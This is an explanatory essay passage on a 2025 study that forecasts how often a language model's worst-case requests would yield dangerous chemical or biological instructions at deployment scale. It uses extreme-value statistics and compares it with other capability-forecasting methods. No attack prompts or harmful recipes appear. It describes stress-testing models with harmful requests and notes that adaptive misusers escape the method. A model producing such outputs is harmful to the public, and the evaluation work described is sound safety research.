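A finished model can have a dangerous ability that it almost never shows. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so failures are rare, and a test with a thousand requests may find none even though some would occur among the billions that users send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate how bad the worst of those requests would be. The team, mostly from Anthropic, included Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper.

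For each request, they measure the probability *p* that the model produces the harmful output. This can be far below one in a million and still be measurable, because it follows from the model's token probabilities. They convert it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many measurements, shows that the upper tails of very different distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel form, in which the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ is a straight line, *a*ψ + *b*, with *a* negative. Setting this share to 1/*n* gives the score that one request in *n* exceeds:

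ψₙ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

Converting back to a probability gives a power law in the number of requests:

−ln *p*ₙ = e^(*b*/*a*) × *n*^(1/*a*)

They estimate *a* and *b* from only the ten highest scores in the test, because only the tail matters. Suppose the worst request in a hundred has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and the worst in a thousand has a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Then −ln *p* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, the worst request in 10,000 succeeds 0.2% of the time, the worst in 100,000 1.7%, and the worst in a million 6.5%.

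This law describes rare events, which the average in the loss law obscures. The reason to expect it is similar to the reason to expect simple laws in physics. The sum of many small independent effects tends towards a bell curve whatever the effects are, and the largest of many values similarly tends towards a standard distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues' result on repeated attempts also depends on the tail of a distribution, but that tail consists of the problems a model is least likely to solve.

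Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail-based method, which may matter more for safety than the difference in average error.

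A model can be unsafe in heavy use even if any single request is unlikely to produce a harmful output. If 500,000 requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, the chance that at least one does is about 39%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when forecasting from 1,000 requests.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute but misses every other answer that gives the same information. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled many answers to each request and checked them for a telltale keyword. The tail was often still close to a straight line, and forecasts of when the worst request would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

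The method assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests, and this is its main weakness. People who want to misuse a model adapt, and once someone finds a trick that works, others copy it. Jones and colleagues did not study how requests change in this way. Their largest extrapolation also covered only about three powers of ten, but going from a thousand test requests to a billion real ones would require six.

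### Lead time, error and blind spots

| Method | Lead tested | Error | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability scores, extrapolated by date | Months in earlier tests, about a year for the 2026 forecasts | 8 to 10 percentage points in earlier tests | Skills that the benchmarks don't cover, and gains from new training methods |
| Length of cyber tasks, extrapolated by date | A few months | Newer models far exceeded both estimated trends | Changes of pace, and abilities beyond the longest task |
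| Fine-tuning small models | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Under 0.1 nats of loss | Skills without training examples, or that combine many others |
| Extreme-value statistics | 10 to 900 times as many requests | Within a factor of ten 72% of the time | New kinds of request, and anything about the next model |

The leads in the table are in different units, but those for fine-tuning can be roughly converted to months. If compute doubles every nine months and nothing else changes, factors of 1.9 and 4.3 correspond to 8 and 19 months. If better algorithms make effective compute double every 4.2 months, they correspond to only 4 and 9 months. That is about as long as Anthropic's interval between Risk Reports, or somewhat longer. It is probably enough time to design a safeguard but not to pass a law.

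Extreme-value statistics requires the finished model, so it can't give warning before training. Its purpose is narrower, but it is the only one of these methods that can predict whether a model that passed its tests will fail in use. Extrapolation by date requires no access to the next model, or even to the current one's parameters, so a government can do it, but it doesn't show which company's model will be the first to reach a dangerous capability threshold.

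These methods are better than the loss law for forecasting danger because they measure things closer to it, but their forecasts cover shorter ranges and have larger errors than the loss law's forecasts of loss. They also require someone to name the ability in advance. AISI can follow a trend in cyberattack ability because it built a set of cyber tasks, and Jones and colleagues could look for 19 substances because they had a list of them.
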